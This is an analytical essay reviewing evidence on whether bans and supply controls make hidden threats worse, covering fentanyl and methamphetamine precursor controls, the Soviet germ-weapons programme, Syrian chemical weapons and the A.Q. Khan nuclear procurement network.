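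The timing of fentanyl's spread supports critics of the claim that bans make drugs stronger. Experts had recognised fentanyl's cost advantage by the 1970s, yet it did not become a major illegal drug until about 2015. Caulkins and Humphreys credit the police, who quickly shut down several earlier outbreaks. They also argue that prohibition protects people by keeping most illegal drugs expensive. Where governments relaxed cannabis laws, the price of a given amount of THC dropped by 90% or more. Caulkins and Humphreys expect that a similar drop for heroin or methamphetamine would lead to more addiction and death. The opioid crisis itself began with prescription drugs that were legal and closely regulated.

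Caulkins and Humphreys see an advantage in driving the trade out of sight. Closing an open-air drug market doesn't end the sales, but it spares the neighbours disorder and crime, and people trying to quit no longer meet a dealer every day. This is plausible for street drugs, where keeping dealers visible prevents little harm.

Enforcement can also lead to deaths without making drugs stronger. A study of Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis, found that fatal overdoses rose near police opioid seizures for up to three weeks. Jennifer Carroll, a co-author, told Undark that users who lose their regular supplier no longer know how much to take. The danger comes from not knowing the strength of the new supply, which may be stronger or weaker than the old one.

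### China's controls and the fall in deaths

China used to ban fentanyl's chemical relatives one at a time, so chemists could stay ahead of the law by altering the molecule. In May 2019 it banned the whole class. Chinese sellers then largely stopped mailing finished fentanyl to American customers and instead sold precursors, the chemicals used to make it, to Mexican traffickers who made the fentanyl themselves. The ban displaced the product, the place of manufacture and the supplier. American deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising and peaked at 76,000 in 2023.

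The precursor trade is partly visible. *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026) combined shipping data with records of violence to look for Mexican importers of chemicals that might go into synthetic drugs. But many such chemicals also have lawful uses, so a shipment can appear in customs records without anyone knowing what it is for.

Opioid deaths then fell faster than almost anyone had expected. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports 81,250 deaths nationally from all opioids in 2022, 79,002 in 2023 and 53,772 in 2024. The provisional count for 2025 is 39,931, less than half the 2022 total, but it may rise.

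Kasey Vangelov and colleagues, including Caulkins and Reuter, proposed an explanation in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They suggest that a major disruption, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", reduced the fentanyl supply from 2023. In DEA data, the purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25% to 11% by the end of 2024. Seizures declined, and Reddit users wrote more often of a "drought". American health policy or border enforcement cannot easily explain why deaths also fell in Canada. According to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, the DEA's 2025 assessment cites signs that Mexican cartels were having trouble getting precursors because some Chinese suppliers had become wary.

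If this account is right, pressure on the supply made fentanyl weaker, the opposite of the iron law. The price argument can explain this, because a shortage of precursors raises the cost of the drug itself, whereas hiding adds the same cost to every package. If a shortage quadruples production costs in the earlier example, they rise to 8 for the weak package and 16 for the strong one. With the hiding cost still at 6, the prices are 14 and 22, and the ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.57. Weak packages become relatively more attractive again, so sellers dilute the drug.

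The main reply, *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, September 2026), compared the DEA's national purity series with monthly fentanyl death rates in four regions. Purity doubled from 12.8% to 25.8%, and then fell from 24.7% to 11.2%.

| Region | Change in death rate while purity rose (July 2022 – September 2023) | Change in death rate while purity fell (October 2023 – September 2024) |
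|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Deaths in three regions were already falling while the drug supposedly got stronger. Dasgupta and colleagues also found that overdose deaths tracked inflation and consumer confidence more closely than they tracked purity, though neither has a direct pharmacological link to overdoses. Many things changed in the same direction after the pandemic, so a correlation is weak evidence of a cause.

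Their other main criticism partly undercuts the regional comparison. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated on testing wholesale seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what users buy. The drugs users bought may therefore not have become purer, which could explain why deaths didn't follow the recorded rise in purity. But the same sampling problem also makes the recorded fall in purity, on which Vangelov and colleagues rely, unreliable.

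Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, used a different measure, the share of drug seizures that contained any fentanyl. That share fell from 28.8% to 23.2%, a change they associate with about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9% of the total decline. Supply could have had a larger effect than this, because the share would stay the same even if every bag contained half as much fentanyl as before.

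Evidence from outside police laboratories suggests some disruption to the fentanyl supply. Fentanyl concentrations fell in the urine of people entering methadone treatment in Chicago, and the Reddit posts don't depend on what the DEA chose to test. But opioid deaths in Toronto peaked in late 2020 or early 2021, while purity there stayed high into early 2024. Other likely causes of the fall in deaths include wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, more people smoking the drug instead of injecting it, and fewer new users. In 2022, before anyone spoke of a drought, one model predicted that opioid deaths would peak in 2023.

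A supply disruption probably contributed to the fall in deaths, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause. The abstract of the *Science* paper only suggests the connection and describes the Chinese role as possible. Driscoll (2026), summarising the paper for the University of Maryland, is more confident. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* criticises attributing the fall to reduced supply. Even Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, who defended the iron law before Congress in 2023, called the paper excellent, though he favours explanations such as naloxone and safer drug use.

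Caulkins does not think seizing drugs achieves much, because traffickers "can usually just replace" a lost shipment, he told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026). Replacing a chemical that every laboratory needs may be harder, but *Combating illicit fentanyl* had already suggested that tighter Chinese rules might move the trade to India. The Partnership to End Addiction points out that Vangelov and colleagues have no explanation for why traffickers had not yet found new suppliers or ingredients. Methamphetamine producers eventually found them after earlier controls on their precursors.

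## Controls on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine

Methamphetamine is a synthetic stimulant whose effects resemble those of cocaine but last much longer. Its producers long relied on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, also the active ingredients in many cold and sinus medicines. Making the drug is fairly simple, but making these two ingredients takes a complex industrial process that few companies carry out. Governments therefore hoped to cut off supplies to thousands of hidden laboratories by controlling a few legal suppliers.

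### The shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 the US government closed two large suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used California records to track what happened to the drug and its users.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Complete within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
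| Hospital admissions | −50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | −35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Property and violent crime | No substantial fall | |

Drug tests on people under arrest also showed 55% less methamphetamine use. The price recovered within four months, long before hospital admissions did, so price alone would have understated how long the shortage lasted. The drop in purity contradicts the iron law of prohibition but fits the price argument.

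The best overview of later research is *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a review of 26 studies by Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray (2025). According to its summary of the Californian results, hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change when methamphetamine admissions fell. A general change in policing or record-keeping is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall. The results also suggest that few users switched to those drugs, although alcohol admissions rose slightly and marijuana arrests increased.

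It is less certain that the closures alone caused the shortage. In August 1995 a new federal rule extended controls to ephedrine tablets and gave the DEA more power to oversee suppliers. James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu, who studied a series of such rules, credit this one with a 48% fall in Californian hospital admissions. In a later paper, they and a colleague report that purity fell by 68 percentage points across the continental United States, close to the 70 points Dobkin and Nicosia report for California. The two teams almost certainly measured the same event but attributed it to different causes. Giommoni and colleagues nevertheless count it as two successes. The rule and the closures may well have worked together, since closer oversight makes it harder for another supplier to take over the business.

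### Successive US rules

Congress first regulated the two ingredients in a 1988 law, but only as bulk powder, so producers bought tablets instead. Later laws covered more products but still left gaps. For example, the 1996 and 2000 laws limited sales of cold medicines but exempted blister packs. According to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013), each federal law led producers to switch to sources that were still unregulated.

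The rules did not all fail, however. Cunningham and Liu's results for hospital admissions in California depend on whose ingredients a rule covered:

| Rule took effect | Producers mainly affected | Change in admissions | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Large | −35% | Up to 3 years |
| 1995 | Large | −48% | Admissions rose again after 6 months |
| 1996 | Small | None found | |
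| 1997 | Large | −53% | Admissions rose again after 1 year |

The 2000 law, which also targeted small producers, had no measurable effect on treatment admissions. One study found that the drug became purer and cheaper afterwards.

Meanwhile, police found more and more laboratories. They seized 5,786 in the year before a U.S. Senate hearing (1999), where the opening statement partly credited police effort for the high number. The number of laboratories is also a poor measure of supply, since a thousand kitchen laboratories may produce less than one large one.

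### Cold medicines behind the counter

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Most limited how much a customer could buy, required identification and moved the medicines out of customers' reach. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare those that already had a law with those that did not yet.

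They estimate that the laws reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36%. The laws affected small laboratories most, so domestic production fell by less, about 25%. The researchers found no sign that the drug's price rose, after adjusting for quality, and no significant change in arrests or in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals. These measures could have missed a small reduction in use, but most users evidently found another supply.

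That supply came from Mexico. Freylejer and Orr (2023), whose study Giommoni and colleagues include in their review, estimate that the controls more than doubled the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States. The share of the drug that came from abroad rose from around 60% to 75–85% near the Mexican border, and from 40% to 60–75% in the areas farthest from it. These imports offset between 62% and 83% of the price increase that the controls would otherwise have caused.

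Stricter rules had a similar result. Mississippi began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in 2010, and laboratory seizures there fell by 50% to 77%, depending on the study. In *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs*, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2014) also looked for an effect on price and found none.

Closing small laboratories has value even if drug use does not fall, because the laboratories leave toxic waste that is expensive to clean up. The effect of the pharmacy limits on other crime is unclear. D'Este (2015) found in a preliminary draft of *Drugs and Crime in the US* that the limits reduced property and violent crime by 8–16%, but Giommoni and colleagues report that the published version found a small increase.

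### Production moves to Mexico

Mexico tightened its own rules from 2005 and banned pseudoephedrine in 2008. The ban had no measurable effect in the United States, though drug treatment admissions in Mexico fell by 15%. Admissions fell much further, by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, after a police operation in 2007 closed a pharmaceutical company that was diverting chemicals to traffickers. Both declines lasted only until 2008.

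Weak evidence from surveys suggests a longer benefit in the United States. The share of people who reported using methamphetamine in the past year fell by 35% and recovered only partly by 2013, but the surveys missed much of what happened next. *Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations and Associated Clinical Outcomes and Costs* notes in its introduction that national surveys recorded a decline in use between 2002 and 2014, although deaths from amphetamine-type stimulants rose by more than 250% between 2008 and 2015.

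As Mexican supplies tightened in 2008 and 2009, small American laboratories became more common again. People worked in groups, each buying the legal limit of cold medicine and pooling their purchases. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* describes how smaller, less detectable production methods spread through rural areas. These methods yielded little methamphetamine, and its quality was poor.

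The large Mexican producers got around the limits on cold medicines by switching to other, less restricted chemicals. By 2010 most of the methamphetamine in the United States was made from these chemicals, and the DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025) puts the share at more than 98% of the seized samples it analysed in 2023. Limits on cold medicines now barely affect the American supply. When Mexico restricted some of the replacement chemicals too, producers turned to unregulated chemicals that can be used to make them.

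The drug is now purer than before the 1995 shortage. Seized samples averaged 95% purity through 2024, compared with 90% in California before the closures. The price of a pure gram also fell for a time, from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%, according to DEA figures cited in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*.

The price had therefore fallen far below its 2007 level, but perhaps not below its level before 1995. Giommoni and colleagues report that the price rose by $70 during the 1995 shortage. If that tripled the price, it had started at about $35, presumably per gram, which is less than $66 even after adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure covers only California. The DEA now describes the market as inundated, so prices may have dropped further after 2015. In July 2026, federal agents in Florida blamed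 a surge in methamphetamine on the rising cost of cocaine, according to *Meth surge hits Palm Beach County* (Hussey, 2026).

Methamphetamine has stayed highly pure even though federal sentencing rules give dealers a strong incentive to dilute it. A dealer caught with a methamphetamine mixture faces the same sentence as one caught with a tenth as much of the pure drug or of "Ice", which is at least 80% pure. A witness told the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) that sentencing by purity no longer makes sense. Nearly all the methamphetamine on sale is now pure, so purity does not distinguish a major trafficker from a street dealer.

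The controls may not have caused all of this. Mexican groups supplied about half the American market before the pharmacy limits, and their lower costs might have driven out domestic laboratories anyway. Demand also changed, as more opioid users began taking methamphetamine. *Crecen estragos por las metanfetaminas en México* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that treatment for methamphetamine disorders in Mexico increased 25-fold between 2015 and 2023, but a large local industry is only one possible reason. The evidence that the controls sped up the move is strongest for 2004–2006, when imports replaced much of what American laboratories had produced.

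### What a temporary shortage is worth

A control on an ingredient works for roughly as long as producers take to find another supplier or ingredient. Suppose hospital admissions fall by half at once and then return steadily to their old level over 18 months, roughly as they did after 1995. The average reduction over the period is 25%, so the control prevents as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. This is probably an underestimate, because methamphetamine use was rising before the shortage and might have continued to rise.

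Those admissions do not have to happen later. Someone who survives the shortage without an overdose has gained something even if the drug becomes cheap again, and some people who would have tried it during those months may never do so. These gains must be weighed against the cost of enforcement, the inconvenience to people with colds, and any extra harm from the industry that emerges afterwards. A small permanent increase in harm can outweigh a large temporary fall. Nobody knows how the new industry's harm compares with what the old one would have done, but if it were 10% greater each month, it would cancel the gain from the shortage after 45 months.

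A shortage is more useful if the authorities use it to prepare for producers' next move, which American lawmakers mostly failed to do. They exempted blister packs in 1996, watched producers exploit the gap, and exempted them again in 2000. Funding was also limited. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, a summary of a newspaper investigation, reports that the DEA spent $20 million a year on tracking the two ingredients, compared with $700 million for destroying coca crops in South America. The newspaper argued for working with the foreign manufacturers. The DEA had obtained close cooperation from the Swiss, Czech and Indian governments in the 1990s, according to the Office of Justice Programs, but traffickers diverted shipments from other distributors and began using substitutes.

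The time gained also depends on the drug. Giommoni and colleagues report that a 2006 US rule on a chemical used to process cocaine doubled the drug's price and cut past-year use by 32%, with little or no recovery after at least five years. They suggest that cocaine producers have fewer substitute chemicals than methamphetamine producers and cannot move as easily. Caulkins called the results "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated". Every country gets its cocaine from South America, so if the rule caused these changes, other countries should have had shortages too. Until someone checks whether they did, the cocaine result is weak evidence that an input control can work for many years.

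### Fewer, larger and more distant producers

Small laboratories are hard to count, but they are easy to find by chance because they are close to neighbours and local police and leave waste behind. Finding one achieves little, since it supplies few people and someone else can set up another.

A large producer is a better target for the authorities, at least while it depends on a supplier that it cannot quickly replace. The closures of 1995 and 2007 each reduced treatment admissions by a third or more, and no seizure of small laboratories had nearly as large an effect. Large producers also need chemicals in bulk, and bulk shipments pass through ports and leave commercial records. Those records help the authorities only if they are accurate. The DEA reports that traffickers mislabel shipments from China, or send them to legitimate companies in Mexico and Central America and divert them from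 there.

Distance removes much of the advantage police gain when laboratories are larger. American police can raid a laboratory in Missouri, but they depend on the Mexican government to act against one in Mexico. Reason's *Congress Restricted Access to Allergy Pills* quotes a New York Times account of a US threat assessment, according to which Mexican cartels could "easily" get around their government's import restrictions. The Times reported that officials had delayed the assessment's release, apparently to avoid friction with Mexico.

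The Czech Republic had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Its market consisted mainly of small producers until the government restricted medicines containing pseudoephedrine in 2009. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that arrests and poisonings did not fall, but that organised crime groups and foreign nationals, who could obtain the ingredients in neighbouring countries, became more involved.

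American officials probably know more about today's methamphetamine industry than they knew about the kitchen laboratories. They can name the main organisations and tell from samples how these groups make the drug. They know much less about individual sites. In 2024 US police found only 8 of the sites where traffickers prepare one smuggled form of the drug for sale, down from 34 the year before. The DEA thinks traffickers may be giving up this form because the market is already full, but the count would also fall if traffickers were hiding the sites better.

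## The Soviet germ-weapons programme after the 1972 ban

Governments, like drug producers, can secretly break a ban. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile germ weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it, signed it and secretly violated it on a huge scale. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), no other nation has ever had such a large or sophisticated programme. The programme began in 1928, 44 years before the treaty, and Soviet leaders had nearly always kept it secret, so it is a weaker example of a ban driving a threat underground than it first appears.

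### A treaty without inspections

President Nixon ended the American germ-weapons programme in November 1969. Britain, which had also given up its programme, had already proposed a treaty against such weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas described the Soviet side in a 2012 book based partly on interviews with former weapons scientists. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971, because the documents are still classified.

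Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in about 1973 that claimed to develop medicines and vaccines. Some of its work was civilian, but sources disagree about how much. In *Nuclear blindness*, Davis (1999) says civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. FAS counts about 40 facilities and says the staff was split about evenly between weapons and cures.

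Estimates of the workforce differ almost as much. Davis suggests at least 50,000 people in Biopreparat and another 15,000 in the Defence Ministry's own laboratories. FAS gives 25,000 to 32,000 in a network of military and civilian laboratories, plus about 10,000 in the Defence Ministry's. Davis's total may be higher partly because it includes workshops, garages and cover operations. Both sources list fewer people in the ministry's laboratories, yet Zilinskas, in an earlier article, calls the military part of the programme the larger and more important one. Nearly everything outsiders know comes from former Biopreparat employees, so the military figures are probably the least reliable.

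### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Secrecy made the work more dangerous in this case, as well as harder to see. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that the health authorities might have saved more lives if they had known.

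The first report abroad appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified records to describe what followed. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks. They had had this evidence for months but hadn't known what to look for. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual.

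The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence, and he doubted that a leak from the facility was to blame. He had reason to be cautious. In the same period the United States accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that accusation turned out to be unsubstantiated. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. The United States was right about Sverdlovsk, but without access to the city, outsiders could not easily judge whether such an accusation was sound.

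Meselson finally visited Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility. The zone matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, and livestock had died farther along the same line. Fifteen years after the outbreak, the researchers concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the facility.

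The accident led the Soviet government to move production rather than end it. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief, later said that the head of the KGB had ordered the plant scrapped, but that the laboratories "were simply moved". A new facility at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan replaced the lost capacity. American officials and scientists did not see it until 1995.

### Defectors and failed inspections

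By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence had collected a good deal of evidence against the Soviet Union. But *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) recounts that it took a defector to get senior policymakers' attention. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the scale of the programme.

Kremlin records published by Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show that in January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West a little more about Sverdlovsk and exchanging some information. The defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier claims that the Soviet Union had never had germ weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down. The American and British ambassadors protested in May, but in August the Soviet foreign minister still told his American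 counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, choosing places that Pasechnik knew well. Long negotiations beforehand had given the Soviets time to clean up. Officials closed off some rooms on the pretext of quarantine, and at one institute senior staff contradicted a technician who had admitted to suspicious research. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who had helped host the visits, defected in 1992 and confirmed the deception.

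Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told President Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true, and he said so publicly in May. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed an agreement on further visits. Russia insisted on inspecting Western sites in return, including two owned by the drug company Pfizer. The visits greatly alarmed the American pharmaceutical industry, and Kelly thinks they contributed to the US rejection of a proposed inspection system for the treaty in 2001. The talks with Russia had already faded by then, ending with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996 that went unanswered.

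Foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories, and three of them were still closed in 2014, according to Leitenberg. Defectors could not fill this gap because they came from Biopreparat and knew little about the military side. At the sites the defectors did know, their information and the inspections were more useful together than separately. The visitors learned from Pasechnik's information where to go and which explanations to doubt, and their visits then confirmed his account, though none produced a "smoking gun".

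Countries set up a working group in 2022 to consider how to strengthen the treaty, including through verification. Dando and Whitby (2024) thought rapid progress was unlikely.

### What the ban changed

The ban probably did not make the programme larger. Zilinskas attributes the expansion mainly to genetic engineering and to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up with Western biology and knew the military was the best source. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Some officers thought germ weapons were useless, and Nixon's decision to renounce them may have strengthened their case, making the expansion slightly less likely.

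Soviet distrust weakened this effect. The KGB told scientists in the programme that the United States was still secretly developing germ weapons. A Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The United States was partly responsible for the distrust, because for more than a year after Nixon's announcement the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme.

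Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the false reports "may have led" to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. In his 2014 summary, Leitenberg concludes that the reports did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both may be true, since a government that had already decided to cheat could still choose to make more of one weapon. Inspections might have made the KGB's story less believable, though not to the KGB's own leaders, who Zilinskas says must have known that the American programme had ended.

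The evidence that the ban increased secrecy is better. Zilinskas writes that the programme was classified more highly than even nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. In the early 1990s John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet planners about military strategy. The planners discussed nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons, but the words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the two published volumes. The omission suggests secrecy, though people who planned nuclear wars may have known nothing about germ weapons.

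Davis says that Biopreparat's main purpose was to hide work that had previously gone on only in Defence Ministry establishments. Biopreparat also gave the military access to civilian geneticists, so the Soviet Union might have created something similar without a treaty. The programme was secret long before the ban. In 1938, when the defence commissar boasted that the country was fully prepared to use such weapons, his superiors considered it a gross indiscretion. The ban therefore added to secrecy that already existed.

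The ban also led Western governments to stop looking for violations. According to Davis, they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved knowledgeable staff to other jobs after the American programme ended and the treaty was signed. A senior British official called the threat "nebulous" in 1979, even after the Sverdlovsk leak. Critics of bans usually expect offenders to hide better, but in this case governments also watched less closely, a mistake they could have avoided at little cost.

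The 1972 ban gave Britain and the United States a reason to demand an explanation from the Soviet Union in 1990, since all three countries were the treaty's official custodians. If germ weapons had been legal, Gorbachev could have refused to discuss them without having to deny that they existed.

### Programmes that ended or never started

The United States, by contrast, gave up a programme that had been able to produce hundreds of tons of agent a month. It destroyed its stockpile in 1971–1972 and converted the facilities, and journalists watched the disposal. But Nixon decided to end the programme more than two years before the treaty, so the treaty only helped make that decision permanent.

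The treaty did not stop other countries from starting programmes. ATSU, an American medical university, cites US government statements that four countries had offensive programmes when they signed and ten had them by 1989, though China appears twice in its list of the ten. Iraq, which also hid nuclear work, said its germ-weapons programme began in 1974, and it first ran the programme through an ostensibly civilian organisation.

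Carus (2017), in *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, finds that the number of active programmes peaked in 1990, at possibly eight. He lists 23 countries that had, probably had or possibly had a programme at some point, three that considered one and dropped the idea, and 18 that never had one. These add up to only 44 countries, so the count leaves out most of the world. Nobody knows how many of those governments would have built germ weapons if they had been legal. Carus adds that most programmes were small, and that only the American and Soviet ones could have killed on a scale similar to nuclear weapons.

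The situation today is better, but uncertain. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), part of the US National Defense University, knows of no public report that any country maintains a large germ-weapons programme, and of very little use of these weapons since 1945. It also says the United States cannot confirm that past illegal programmes have ended.

### Chemical weapons, with inspections

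The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stockpiles and let inspectors check them. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states. On 7 July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed everything they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes by its count. Russia and the United States had declared about 70,000 tonnes of this between them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

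The inspectors could confirm the destruction only of weapons that countries had declared. Many governments accuse Russia of keeping a secret stock, and Syria did keep one. When Syria joined in 2013, it declared 26 locations, but from 2014 the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was accurate or complete, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Proof came only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new government opened the sites. In May 2026, inspectors announced they had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press, 2026). More than 100 other sites may be linked to the programme, according to Army Times. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) reports that the new government had handed over about 100,000 documents by October.

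| | Soviet germ weapons | Syrian chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Start of secret expansion or false declaration | End of 1971 | 2013 |
| Specific grounds for suspicion | 1979, after 8 years | 2014, after about 1 year |
| Strong evidence | 1989, after 18 years | 2026, after nearly 13 years |
| Source of that evidence | A defector | A change of government |
| Still unknown | What happened in the military laboratories | Whether the additional sites held weapons |

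Inspections did much more to speed up suspicion than to speed up proof. Suspicion alone did not protect Syrians either. Assad's forces dropped bombs on two towns in 2017, three years after the OPCW first had doubts, and inspectors found bombs of the same type among other weapons in 2026.

Even so, Syria's declaration gave inspectors a list of places and quantities to check against what they found, and they could see from its gaps what to ask about. The Soviet government never had to submit such a list. Outsiders had little evidence of the expansion for its first eight years, and they learned the programme's real scale only after 18 years, when one of its directors left the country.

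## The A.Q. Khan network and nuclear export controls

Unlike the Soviet Union, which had the scientists and factories to make germ weapons by itself, most countries that have wanted nuclear weapons needed foreign equipment. Since the 1970s, the exporting countries have tried to withhold that equipment. From the mid-1970s until 2003, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around their export controls with the help of engineers and traders on four continents. He first equipped Pakistan and then sold to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

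Khan dealt in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tube, called the rotor, so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. The gas near the middle then contains slightly more uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. One machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant passes it through hundreds or thousands of them. At about 5% uranium-235 the product can fuel a power station, and the same machines can enrich it further to the roughly 90% suitable for a bomb. Ordinary metal would break at these speeds, so the rotor has to be made of strong aluminium or an even stronger alloy called maraging steel. The machine also needs precise bearings, magnets and inverters, which control the motor. Few companies could make such parts in the 1970s, so governments had a manageable number of products and sellers to watch. The National Security Archive's *Early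 Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* reports that, as early as 1960, American officials recommended keeping new designs secret and placing exported machines under safeguards, meaning international inspections and accounting.

### A stolen design and a list of suppliers

India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, using technology that other countries had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States then persuaded the main exporters to coordinate their export controls in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Clary (2004) points out in *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* that Pakistan, which had lost a war to India in 1971, therefore faced restrictions that India never had. Canada, for example, stopped supplying fuel for Pakistan's reactor in Karachi.

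Khan was then working in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he visited Urenco's plant without official clearance within a week of starting the job in 1972, and Dutch intelligence soon began to watch him. In September 1974 he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Later that year he spent 16 days translating advanced centrifuge designs without supervision. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers.

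Pakistan had started buying parts before Khan arrived. In August 1975 a physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company about inverters. Gordon Corera, a BBC journalist who wrote a book on Khan, described the later purchases in the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006). Khan's agents visited businessmen at home with the stolen drawings. If a businessman asked, say, $1,000 for a part, the agents offered $1,500.

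They also hid the real buyer behind front companies and named false end users in their paperwork. Khan said in 1999 that offshore firms, including some in Japan and Singapore, had bought equipment for a commission of 15–25% (Albright, 2001, *Preventing Illegal Exports*). With both surcharges, Corera's $1,000 part would have cost up to $1,875, a small obstacle for a government that wants a bomb.

Britain and the United States tried to cut off these purchases. In November 1978 they asked other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to deny Pakistan sensitive equipment, and the National Security Archive counts about 300 such American appeals over the next three years. Britain banned exports of inverters, but West Germany insisted that its safeguards were already adequate, according to DefenceTalk. A year later, an American ambassador lobbied senior officials in four European countries and found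 "little enthusiasm", DNA India reports.

By then Pakistan had the basic technology. It first enriched uranium in April 1978, seven months before the appeals began. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) summarises an interview in which Khan claimed that the plant reached 90% enrichment by early 1983, and that in December 1984 he told Pakistan's president a bomb could be ready to test within a week. Khan liked to boast, but Laufer's chronology also shows Pakistan producing enough uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s.

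### From buying to selling

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Pakistan was also replacing its first centrifuge, the aluminium-rotor P1, with the faster, steel-rotor P2. Khan was left with surplus parts and a set of suppliers that other governments would pay to use. Western intelligence agencies apparently missed the change because they thought he was still buying only for Pakistan.

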